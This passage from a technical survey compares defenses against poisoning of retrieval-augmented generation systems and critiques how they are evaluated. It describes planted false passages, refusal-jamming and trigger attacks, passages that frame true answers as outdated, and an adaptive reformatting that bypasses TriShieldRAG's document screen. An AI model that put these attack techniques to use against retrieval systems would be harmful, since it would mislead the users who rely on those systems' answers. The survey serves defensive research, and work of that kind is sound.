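TrustRAG's accuracy figures on HotpotQA are harder to explain. With five planted passages, clustering removed nearly everything retrieved, so the model had to rely almost entirely on its memory. Yet Mistral Nemo, which answers 57% of these questions from memory, scored 75% with TrustRAG, and Llama scored 67%, compared with 38% from memory. Longer replies may have had more chances to contain the correct answer string, which is a reason to rescore TrustRAG's outputs by another method.

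### SeCon-RAG: three consistency checks

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract three things from each document before checking it: the entities it mentions (such as "OpenAI" and "Tim Cook"), the relations between them (such as "is CEO of") and the document's intent. The method uses this information in two stages.

SeCon-RAG's first stage filters the collection with two tests. One flags documents that cluster too tightly, and the other uses a language model to compare each document's network of entities with those of ten hand-checked documents. To avoid losing useful text, SeCon-RAG removes a document only if both tests flag it. The paper's clustering formula flags documents far from a cluster's center, which is the opposite of what its text describes.

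The second stage checks each retrieved document in three ways:

- Does it fit the question?
- Is it consistent with the other retrieved documents?
- Is it consistent with what the model already knows?

The model then labels the document as poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and answers only from the trustworthy ones.

With 20% poisoning, SeCon-RAG's attack success rate was equal to or lower than TrustRAG's for all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. The median reduction was about three percentage points. With Mistral on HotpotQA, for example, the rate was 58% without a defense, 22% with Astute RAG, 14.5% with TrustRAG and 4.5% with SeCon-RAG.

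The second stage contributes most. When PoisonedRAG poisoned all the passages on HotpotQA, removing the first stage raised Mistral's ASR from 8% to 25%, and removing the second raised it to 56%. However, some accuracy figures are doubtful. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model reportedly scored 98% on MS MARCO without an attack, compared with 84% for ordinary RAG and 85% for TrustRAG.

SeCon-RAG is also slower than its competitors because it makes additional model calls. One batch of Natural Questions took 1.06 minutes, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG.

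### MADAM-RAG: debating over several valid answers

Passages can contain different answers to the same question even when all of them are true. "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one answer for the basketball player (1963) and another for the computer scientist (1956). A defense that always chooses one group of passages would discard a correct answer.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, designed MADAM-RAG for such questions:

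1. Assign each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone.
2. Have another copy, the aggregator, compare the answers and write a summary with its reasons. It may keep several answers if they concern different people or things.
3. Show the summary to the agents, each of which can defend or revise its answer.
4. Repeat until the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds or meets a condition for stopping early.

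If a planted document gives the basketball player's birth year as 1998, the debate should keep 1963 and 1956 and drop 1998. Three rounds with five documents would take 18 model calls.

The aggregator improves accuracy more than the debate does. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the aggregator added 19 points on FaithEval, a test of resistance to misinformation, while multiple rounds of debate added 5.3.

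Wang, Prasad and colleagues also built a harder test, RAMDocs, with 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents. Up to two of the documents contain a false answer, and up to two are irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues later added TrustRAG to the comparison.

| Method | Accuracy on RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 (70B) | Accuracy on RAMDocs, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
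| Ordinary RAG | 32.6% | – |
| Astute RAG | 31.8% | 13.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| TrustRAG | 39.6% | 37.6% |

With Llama, MADAM-RAG was less than two points better than ordinary RAG. Wang, Prasad and colleagues found a large remaining gap, especially when some answers had more supporting documents than others. This is a serious weakness against knowledge corruption, because an attacker can create that imbalance by planting more documents.

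### RevPRAG: reading the model's activations

RevPRAG checks for poisoning inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces activations, the numbers that represent the text at that stage. Tan, Luan and colleagues reasoned that these numbers should differ between correct and poisoned responses. Their detector works as follows:

1. Attack a RAG system to collect examples. One class contains correct responses based on accurate passages, and the other contains attacker-chosen responses based on malicious ones.
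2. Record the activations of the prompt's last token in every layer, and rescale them using their mean and standard deviation.
3. Train a neural network to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart.
4. For a new response, find the nearest of 100 labeled examples and assign the same label.

The training uses groups of three examples: an anchor a, an example p of the same class and an example n of the other class. The network learns by reducing this loss:

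L = max( Dist(a, p) − Dist(a, n) + margin, 0 )

If p is 0.4 from the anchor, n is 0.9 from it, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero only when n is at least 1 farther from the anchor than p is.

Across five models and three datasets, RevPRAG detected 97% to 99.9% of poisoned responses and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. On HotpotQA, when only one of five passages was malicious, it still detected 97% to 99% of poisoned responses and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of correct ones. Each check takes about two milliseconds.

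When attacks are rare, most alarms would still be false, as with CleanBase. If 10 of 10,000 responses were poisoned, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

It is also unclear what the detector has learned. All the poisoned examples came from prompts with malicious passages and all the correct ones from prompts with accurate passages, so the detector could succeed by recognizing how PoisonedRAG passages are written, without detecting any conflict with the model's knowledge. The results for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fit this explanation. It must know far fewer facts than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, yet detection on HotpotQA was 97% for both, and GPT-2 XL had fewer false alarms.

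RevPRAG needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model cannot use it themselves. It also flags a response but does not supply a correct one. Tan, Luan and colleagues acknowledge that releasing their code may lead to adaptive attacks.

### Where the model's memory is reliable

Astute RAG, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG all assume that the model's own knowledge is good enough to help resolve conflicts. This often holds on the standard benchmarks because GPT-4o can answer most of their questions without retrieval, so its answers can contradict many false passages.

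Larger models from the same family, which generally know more, tend to benefit more from these defenses. With TrustRAG and one planted passage, the ASR on MS MARCO fell steadily from 26% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Similarly, in *DenialRAG*'s tests with PoisonedRAG, Astute RAG reduced the ASR to 9% on all three datasets with GPT-5.2, but only to between 31% and 51% with GPT-5-mini. Newer models do not always benefit much, however, since the rates for DeepSeek-V4-flash fell by only one or two points.

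A model's own knowledge can also correct common mistakes that nobody planted. Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG raised Llama's accuracy from 27% to 72% on RedditQA, which uses Reddit posts with naturally occurring errors.

When there is no attack, the model's memory is much less reliable for settling disagreements. Wang, Wan and colleagues ran 1,000 questions, including biomedical and obscure ones, through Google Search and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the results. The two answers conflicted for 19.2% of the questions, and in those cases memory was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved text 52.6%.

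About 192 of the 1,000 questions produced a conflict. Memory was right in 91 of them and retrieval in 101. A system that always preferred memory would make ten more mistakes than one that always preferred retrieval. It would match the other system's accuracy only if it also stopped ten successful attacks per 1,000 questions. The defenses here weigh the evidence case by case, which should work better than either fixed rule. But Wang, Wan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often choose between memory and text for poor reasons.

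Relying on memory can also lower accuracy when the model's memory covers less than the collection. On HotpotQA, where Llama's memory is weak, Astute RAG reduced Llama's accuracy from 71% to 65% without an attack. On Natural Questions, where its memory is much better, Astute RAG raised accuracy from 71% to 75%. TrustRAG raised accuracy on both datasets.

Recent events are a harder case because the model's memory may be out of date. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. A true report naming Murati would have conflicted with the memory of a model trained before that day, just as a false one naming Tim Cook would. Several news reports might have outweighed the model's memory, but so could several planted passages. A defense that relies only on the model's memory cannot distinguish real changes from invented ones, and operators often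 use RAG to keep up with changes.

When a fact is obscure, the model has little knowledge of its own to compare with the retrieved passages. On RAMDocs, accuracy without retrieval was only 5.8%, partly because the questions are ambiguous. TrustRAG still had the highest score there, so its comparison of passages must be useful even when the model has little relevant knowledge.

For private facts, such as who approved a company's contract, the model should have no memory to draw on. If it invents an answer anyway, the defense treats it as evidence. If it correctly reports having no answer, the defense can only compare the passages with one another. TrustRAG without internal knowledge is the closest measured case, and one planted passage succeeded against it on 32% to 35% of questions. The rate for private facts could be higher, because Llama could still use its knowledge of the benchmark questions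 while reading the passages.

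## What the success figures measure and what they miss

Most published attack success rates (ASRs) come from searching each reply for the attacker's chosen answer. If that answer is "Tim Cook", the reply "One document names Tim Cook, but that appears to be an error" counts as a successful attack. "I don't know" counts as a successful defense, even if the system gives that reply to every question. ASRs also don't measure how a defense affects answers to questions that nobody attacked.

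### Four answers to each question

Dahal and Xiong designed Aligned RAG Evaluation to separate these effects. For each question, it saves four answers and keeps the target answer, the model and its settings the same throughout:

| Passages retrieved from | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| The clean collection | c0 | c1 |
| The poisoned collection | p0 | p1 |

An answer is *target-positive* if it gives the attacker's answer under the chosen scoring rule. Write r(p0) for the share of questions whose p0 answer is target-positive, and likewise for the other three. The measures are:

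- Prevented, P: the share of questions where p0 is target-positive and p1 is not.
- Introduced, J: the share where p1 is target-positive and p0 is not.
- Net reduction: N = P − J = r(p0) − r(p1)
- Change on clean passages: H = r(c1) − r(c0)
- Contrast: Γ = [r(p0) − r(c0)] − [r(p1) − r(c1)] = N + H

The contrast Γ measures how much the defense reduces the increase in target answers caused by poisoning. It is misleading by itself, because a defense also raises Γ if it makes the model give target answers more often on clean passages.

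Dahal and Xiong tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one PoisonedRAG passage planted for each. By string matching, 60 answers contained the attacker's target when no defense was used. TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts among the rest, removed the target from 20 of these answers but added it to 20 that had not contained it, so the count stayed at 60. On clean passages, the count rose from 17 to 29 with TrustRAG. In percentage points, P and J are both 20, N is 0, H is 12, and Γ is (60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 12. Γ looks favorable only because more answers on clean passages contained the target.

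A paper that counted only prevented attacks would credit TrustRAG with stopping a third of the attacks. Ordinary ASRs measured before and after a defense give the net effect, N, but they cannot distinguish a defense that changed 40 answers from one that changed none if those changes cancel out.

With five planted passages, TrustRAG did much better. It prevented 65 target answers and introduced one, which reduced the count from 96 to 32.

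### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed in the one-passage test. They found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, the defended reply mentioned the target answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each reply endorsed the target answer. The table gives both counts, out of 100, for the same replies. Keyword aggregation is adapted from RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately. The cautionary prompt only warns the model about unreliable evidence.

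| Dataset, planted passages | No defense: string / endorsed | Keyword aggregation | Cautionary prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | 60 / 35 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 | 60 / 11 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 96 / 77 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 | 32 / 9 |
| Natural Questions, 1 | 64 / 42 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 7 |
| Natural Questions, 5 | 92 / 59 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 | 14 / 2 |

In the first row, TrustRAG has no effect by string matching but reduces endorsement from 35 to 11. In the third row, keyword aggregation does slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching but much worse by endorsement. By both measures, the cautionary prompt made the model more vulnerable to a single planted passage.

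The 40 changed pairs account for a net drop of about 10 endorsements, not 24. Most of the rest probably comes from the 40 questions where both replies contained the target string but only the undefended reply endorsed it.

Zou and colleagues had found that string matching agreed well with checking by hand. Reply length probably explains the difference. String matching works for a two-word reply, but TrustRAG's replies to a separate set of clean questions had a median length of about 170 words. The scoring rule therefore penalizes defenses that make the model discuss conflicting evidence.

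The judge was uncertain whether 9 undefended replies and 10 TrustRAG replies in the first row endorsed the target. Even if all 10 TrustRAG replies did, TrustRAG's count would be 21, still below 35. In a blinded check of 100 replies that deliberately included many hard cases, the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 and agreed with the human labels on 64 of those. It was uncertain about another 26. The defenses tested were adaptations of the published ones.

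Small errors in handling replies can affect the results as much as the scoring rule. An early version of the test software saved only the first line of keyword aggregation's final replies. This reduced the method's HotpotQA counts from 60 to 23 and from 91 to 26, which would have put it ahead of TrustRAG in both string-matching tests.

### One planted passage or five

The number of planted passages can also decide whether a defense looks excellent or useless. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieved set looks abnormal. The two best detectors used the spread of the retrieval scores and the gap between scores. Their thresholds came from 500 clean questions and allowed a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

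On HotpotQA, each of the two detectors caught 59 of 60 target-positive answers with one planted passage and none of 96 with five. A single planted passage that closely matches the question stands out because it scores far above the benign ones. Five planted passages filled every slot, leaving no benign passages to compare them with. Even with 20% false alarms allowed, neither detector caught more than 4 of the 96. The score-gap detector failed in the same way when Mistral 7B wrote the answers, catching 78 of 80 with one planted passage and none of 100 with five.

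Similarity filters have the opposite weakness, since they need several planted passages to find a group. The two detectors' near-perfect result also depended on the dataset. On Natural Questions, they caught only 32 and 36 of 64 target answers, even with one planted passage.

### Wrong answers that need genuine evidence

A planted passage can lead a model to a wrong answer without stating that answer. Suppose the question is which university the head of OpenAI attended. A planted passage could name Tim Cook as the head, and a genuine one could state that Cook attended Auburn University. The model would need both passages to answer "Auburn".

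The *split-knowledge probe* tests for such cases by giving the model four versions of the retrieved set, with both passages, only the genuine one, only the planted one, or neither. The other passages stay the same. A case is *strict* if the model gives the target answer only when both passages are present. For a strict case to count as newly induced, the target answer must also be absent from the model's answer based on the clean collection.

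Only 7 of 311 candidates were strict for the smaller Llama model. Retrieval was one obstacle, since both passages reached the model for only 149 candidates, but only about 5% of those were strict. The planted passage alone was enough for 17 of the 27 target answers. With BGE, a different retriever, there were 18 target answers and 2 strict cases.

TrustRAG and keyword aggregation each stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases. But TrustRAG raised the number of target answers counted by string matching from 27 to 37, though some of these replies may again have rejected the target.

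### The 2025 benchmark

Researchers who propose a defense usually choose the attacks, questions and models used to test it. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defenses in one setup. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, three to make the system refuse to answer particular questions, and three to make it refuse whenever a trigger phrase appears. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions from five passages and also judged the answers.

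The attacks were run on five standard datasets and on two expanded versions of each, one adding 5 correct passages per target question and the other adding 30. The table gives attack success rates for black-box PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG: original / +5 / +30 | CorruptRAG-AK: original / +5 / +30 |
|---|---|---|
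| Natural Questions | 62% / 11% / 3% | 88% / 50% / 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% / 20% / 5% | 99% / 47% / 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% / 30% / 8% | 96% / 66% / 44% |

The correct passages made the attack harder by taking slots from malicious passages and giving the model more evidence against those that remained. In the original Natural Questions collection, the system usually retrieved only one passage with the correct answer, so standard tests may overstate the danger for well-documented facts.

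However, the richer collections were unusually favorable to the defender. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the additional passages and put the target question at the start of each one, the same technique that helps PoisonedRAG's passages rank highly. An operator cannot do this without knowing the questions in advance.

The defenses differed widely on the original Natural Questions collection. The vector-length filter removes passages whose vectors are abnormally long. The last column is for JamOracle, an attack that makes the system refuse to answer.

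| Defense | PoisonedRAG: ASR / accuracy | CorruptRAG-AK: ASR / accuracy | JamOracle: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% | 87% / 13% |
| Rewording the question | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% | 97% / 2% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 88% / 12% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 87% / 12% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% | 0% / 78% |
| Astute RAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% | 1% / 73% |
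| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% | 11% / 78% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% | 1% / 74% |

The two filters that examine passages one at a time had almost no effect. InstructRAG and Astute RAG, which change how the model uses the passages, stopped JamOracle but not the attacks that supply a false answer. RobustRAG did better, even though malicious passages filled nearly every retrieval slot, more than its certified guarantee can cover.

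TrustRAG had the lowest attack success rates for attacks promoting false answers, but in the logged runs its first stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when all were benign. The losses were largest on collections with more correct passages, presumably because the additional passages resembled one another.

The ASR also depended on which model wrote the malicious passages. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions rose from 62% to 84% against the same system. Two papers that both test PoisonedRAG can therefore be testing attacks of quite different strength.

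### Shortcuts in the test passages

PoisonedRAG's published code starts each malicious passage with the target question, which a filter can easily detect. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* later reviewed 21 published defense evaluations and confirmed that 8 used passages of this kind. Another 5 used passages with a different giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length.

Deleting only the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages left 93% of them retrievable. But the share missed by a reimplementation of RAGuard, the filter by Cheng and colleagues, rose from 19% to 76%. RAGuard apparently relied heavily on the copied question. That may also explain why it caught fluent passages written by people, if those passages still began with the question.

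Of the 21 evaluations, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, and 11 used exactly 100 questions per dataset. A test of that size has a ten-point margin of error, and many published differences between defenses fall within it.

### Accuracy and refusals

A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. One defense in the study of British building rules came close to this. It compared each answer with its cited evidence and withheld answers it could not confirm. Every configuration with this check refused 69% to 80% of questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by as much as 74 points. In the main experiment, the check never found a contradiction and withheld answers only because it could not confirm them.

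He therefore recommends reporting the refusal rate and clean accuracy with every attack success rate (ASR). Without warnings, users cannot easily spot wrong answers themselves, because poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, handled refusals and clean accuracy more carefully than most. A GPT-5-mini judge sorted each answer into one of seven categories, including hedged answers and failures to answer. Korn counted an attack as successful only if the reply conveyed the target answer and not the correct one. Each ASR below covers only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted passage. All four systems used GPT-5-mini, and the full test had 921 questions.

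| System | Correct without an attack | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG (debate between agents) | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

For ordinary RAG, the planted passage reached the model in every case counted, so the rise in attack success rate from 49.3% to 81.9% comes from persuasion. The recursive model, which writes code to search and compare passages, did best against CorruptRAG-AK. However, it received about 2,600 passages per question instead of 10, and Korn could not separate the effect of its method from dilution by the extra passages.

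Korn's version of MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Many of these failures would have counted in its favor under an ordinary attack success rate (ASR). This version differed from the original, so MADAM-RAG's design may not be the cause.

It is unclear how much accuracy TrustRAG loses on clean questions. Dahal and Xiong tested it on 200 from each dataset, and their judge's verdicts were inconclusive for 147 HotpotQA answers and 139 Natural Questions answers, compared with 80 and 66 without a defense.

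### Time and model calls

Operators also need to know how much benign text a defense removes and how long the defense takes to run. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* measured both for several filters on general, medical, financial and legal collections. It timed the filters on an ordinary processor without a GPU, so the times are useful only for comparing the filters with each other.

| Filter | Benign passages removed | Time per question |
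|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% | 0.50 seconds |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.49 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| Contradiction filter based on ReliabilityRAG | 42.0% | 7.26 seconds |

The perplexity filter's low false-positive rate is not a reason to use it, because the filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's own Natural Questions passages. RAGDefender removed about ten times the share of benign passages that its designers had reported, though on different collections.

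Defenses that call the answering model repeatedly require more computation. *RAGuard* (2026), which shares only its name with the filter by Cheng and colleagues, generates one answer from all k passages and then another with each passage left out in turn. That takes k + 1 calls, or 6 with five passages and 11 with ten. The paper acknowledges that this may be too slow for some uses and suggests reserving the check for high-stakes or low-confidence questions. In Korn's tests, MADAM-RAG accounted for 259 of about 359 hours of computing, partly because its agents ran one after another.

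### Old and new models

Many published results come from tests on small or old models. In the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues examined, the most common models were GPT-4o (31 papers), GPT-4o-mini (20), and GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (12 each). 92% of the papers reported that their method improved protection, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to researchers testing their own defenses. They also had serious concerns about how 61% of the papers handled statistical uncertainty.

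Newer models are not reliably safer. In *DenialRAG*, which planted one passage per question, CorruptRAG-AK's success rate rose from 44% with GPT-4o to 76% with GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, from 57% to 91% on HotpotQA, and from 36% to 69% on MS MARCO. Planted instructions succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2. The 2025 benchmark found all ten models it tested vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the others.

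The next table gives the lowest and highest ASRs that *DenialRAG* measured across five attacks and three datasets.

| Model | No defense | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 47–92% | 37–81% | 39–81% | 13–44% | 9–52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37–90% | 15–45% | 31–82% | 4–29% | 31–77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–99% | 13–37% | 32–87% | 8–37% | 4–12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34–60% | 4–28% | 17–45% | 3–17% | 26–62% |

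Astute RAG had the lowest range of attack success rates for GPT-5.2, and RobustRAG had the lowest for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. These rates come from string matching, so they may include replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. TrustRAG's true rates could therefore be much lower.

*GuardRAG* tested its own similarity filter with GPT-5. With five planted passages per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate was between 0% and 10%. The filter had removed 87% to 100% of the malicious passages before they reached any model, so this result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 itself resists them.

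GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash are no longer their makers' newest models, and *DenialRAG* tested GPT-5.5 only without a defense. The best defense changed from one model to the next, so an operator cannot assume that a published ranking of defenses holds for a newer model.

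## Combining defenses and testing them against an attacker who knows them

Every defense described so far lets some attacks through, so several researchers have combined defenses that act at different points in the pipeline. An attack needs both retrieval and persuasion, so blocking either one stops it. Suppose a document screen, a reranker and an answer check each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 20% get through, which is no better than using one defense.

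An added layer can also provide little extra protection. *RAGuard*, the defense that leaves out one passage at a time and compares the answers, also retrains the retriever to rank false rewrites of a passage below the original. With 10% poisoning on Natural Questions, retraining alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 10.1% to 7.2%. The leave-one-out check alone lowered it to zero, as did the two together. Retraining improved the ranking, placing the right passage in the top five for 31% of questions instead of 26%. But these attacks were weak, and the main experiments had at most one malicious passage among those retrieved. If two malicious passages name Tim Cook, removing either one barely changes the answer, so the check may flag neither. The paper calls this its central known weakness and leaves measuring it to future work.

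### The three layers of TriShieldRAG

*TriShieldRAG* tests the case for layers much more thoroughly. Its designers reasoned that an attacker can study and evade a single check, but that a malicious passage would struggle to pass three different ones:

1. *Document screen.* Score each document for repetitive wording, for patterns typical of known attacks, and for distance from the center of the collection. Block it if the combined score is at least 0.5.
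2. *Trust-weighted reranker.* Give each remaining passage a trust score, sort the passages by it, and drop any that score below 0.35.
3. *Answer check.* Have three models from different companies answer from the same remaining passages. Accept an answer if at least two models agree. Otherwise, drop the least trusted third of the passages, retrieve again and hold one final vote.

The trust score is

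trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1 for a trusted source and 0.5 for an unknown one. Consistency measures how much of a passage's wording also appears in the other retrieved passages. Relevance is the retriever's score, and it has the lowest weight because attackers write their passages to raise it.

Suppose a benign passage from an unknown source has a consistency of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.7. Its trust score is 0.54. A "Tim Cook" passage, also from an unknown source, has 0.8 for both and a trust score of 0.67, so it ranks higher. In the experiments, however, the planted passages were labeled as poisoned, which set their provenance to 0.1 and lowered their trust scores by 0.18. With that label, the "Tim Cook" passage would score 0.49 and rank below the benign one. A real operator would have no such label, and the paper concedes that assuming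 one is unrealistic.

The main test used the full Natural Questions collection of 2,681,468 passages, 100 target questions and the five passages per question that Zou and colleagues published with PoisonedRAG. The retriever returned five passages. In the defended system, Claude, Mistral Small and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model voted on the answers, while the undefended system used one model. The test ran four times on Natural Questions and three times on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million passages.

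### Results against the original and adapted attacks

The designers also tested an attacker who knew how the document screen worked. This attacker changed only the formatting of the documents, kept the false claims word for word, and had no access to the retriever. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Dataset | Defense | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
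| Natural Questions | Perplexity and duplicate filters | 77% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Perplexity and duplicate filters | 85% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

The document screen accounted for nearly all of the success against the original attack. It blocked malicious passages for 99 of the 100 Natural Questions targets, so the reranker and the answer check could add little.

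The screen depended on a single indicator. Every original malicious passage scored exactly 0.500, and the screen caught it only because the rule includes scores equal to the threshold. After the formatting change, no passage scored above 0.31, and the screen blocked none of the 500 malicious passages on any of the three standard datasets. The distance score might have helped, but it was always zero because the software never calculated the center of the collection.

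With the screen bypassed, the complete system did worse on Natural Questions than no defense. The paper's per-question results suggest this was not chance. Across the four runs, the defended system gave the attacker's answer more often than the undefended one on 22 questions and less often on 7, but for many of the 22 the difference was only one run. On HotpotQA, the one-point difference is too small to support a conclusion.

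### When the consistency score favors the attacker

The designers had expected the consistency score to favor benign passages as long as they outnumbered malicious ones, which means up to a poison fraction of 0.5. But the score adds up shared words, and malicious passages for the same question share much of their wording. Two "Tim Cook" passages among five can therefore score higher than the three benign ones.

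To find the real limit, the designers varied the poison fraction and looked for the point where malicious passages began to score higher for consistency than benign ones. They also tried to predict this inversion threshold with a formula:

threshold ≈ b / (m + b)

Here b is the average overlap in wording among benign passages, and m is the average among malicious ones. If m is twice b, the formula gives a threshold of 1/3.

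| Dataset | Original prediction | Formula | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 0.459 | 0.214 |
| HotpotQA | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.251 |
| MS MARCO | 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The Natural Questions threshold was stable, at 0.209 on one half of the questions and 0.219 on the other. One malicious passage in five (0.2) is just below the threshold, and two in five (0.4) is well above it.

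The designers rejected the formula. Before measuring MS MARCO, they had predicted a threshold below 0.214 because they assumed its web passages would have the most varied wording. Those passages had the most uniform wording of the three datasets, and the threshold was more than twice as high as predicted. The formula also puts Natural Questions and HotpotQA in the wrong order. Without a working formula, an operator would have to measure the threshold for each collection using sample malicious passages, and a real attacker's passages might overlap more or less than the samples do.

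The poisoned label did not fully make up for the inversion. When four of the five passages were malicious, the most trusted passage was malicious for 63% of questions in HotpotQA, 32% in Natural Questions and 12% in MS MARCO.

### Why the models agreed on wrong answers

The designers tested the reranker and the answer check without the document screen by placing adapted malicious passages directly among the five passages retrieved for each target question from Natural Questions. Agreement is the average share of votes for the winning answer.

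| Malicious passages among five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |
| Agreement between models | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Questions where the check discarded a benign passage | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement was 0.94 with no attack and 0.96 when nearly every answer was the attacker's, but lower in between. This pattern doesn't fit the paper's description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement measures only whether the passages are consistent with one another, so it is also high when all five name Tim Cook.

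The second round of retrieval is supposed to remove malicious passages when the models disagree. It was most likely to discard a benign passage when there was no attack, because the system treated the models' different phrasings of the same fact as disagreement.

The paper also attributes the increase from 56% to 62% to this step. Once the consistency score favors malicious passages, the system can rank a benign passage as the least trusted and drop it. That explanation fits the design but does not fit the table well, since the check discarded a benign passage for only one question with two malicious passages and for none with three or more. The vote may explain more of the increase. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it. If the undefended system used Claude, adding two weaker models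 could alone have raised the attack success rate.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

A vote improves accuracy only when the voters make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong about 10% of the time. If they are always wrong together, the vote is wrong 20% of the time.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even when nobody has planted documents. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right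 on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Choosing better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models that share a developer or base architecture.

TriShieldRAG's models can also fail together because they all read the same passages. One persuasive "Tim Cook" passage can change all three votes. In RobustRAG, the same passage can change only one of five answers, so isolating the passages limits the attacker's influence in a way that using different models does not. The TriShieldRAG paper reaches the same conclusion but does not test isolation in its own system. Isolation would not have helped when all five passages were malicious, since all five answers would then be false.

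Other multi-agent defenses have a similar weakness. In Cordon-MAS, a 2026 system, one agent turns the retrieved text into a list of claims, another checks the claims against one another, and the model that writes the answer sees only the approved claims. According to Liu and colleagues, malicious passages that supported one another got past 70.3% of these checks.

### How often researchers test informed attackers

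Earlier research on adversarial machine learning had shown that a defense can stop known attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Much of this research concerns image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. *TriShieldRAG* describes three such studies. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered images by designing attacks against each one. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven mainly made it harder for standard attacks to calculate useful changes, without removing the underlying weakness. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defenses.

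Those attacks required careful optimization for each defense, whereas the attacker who defeated TriShieldRAG only had to read its description and change the formatting. A stronger attacker could also optimize the text or learn from the system's answers, so the result does not show the worst case.

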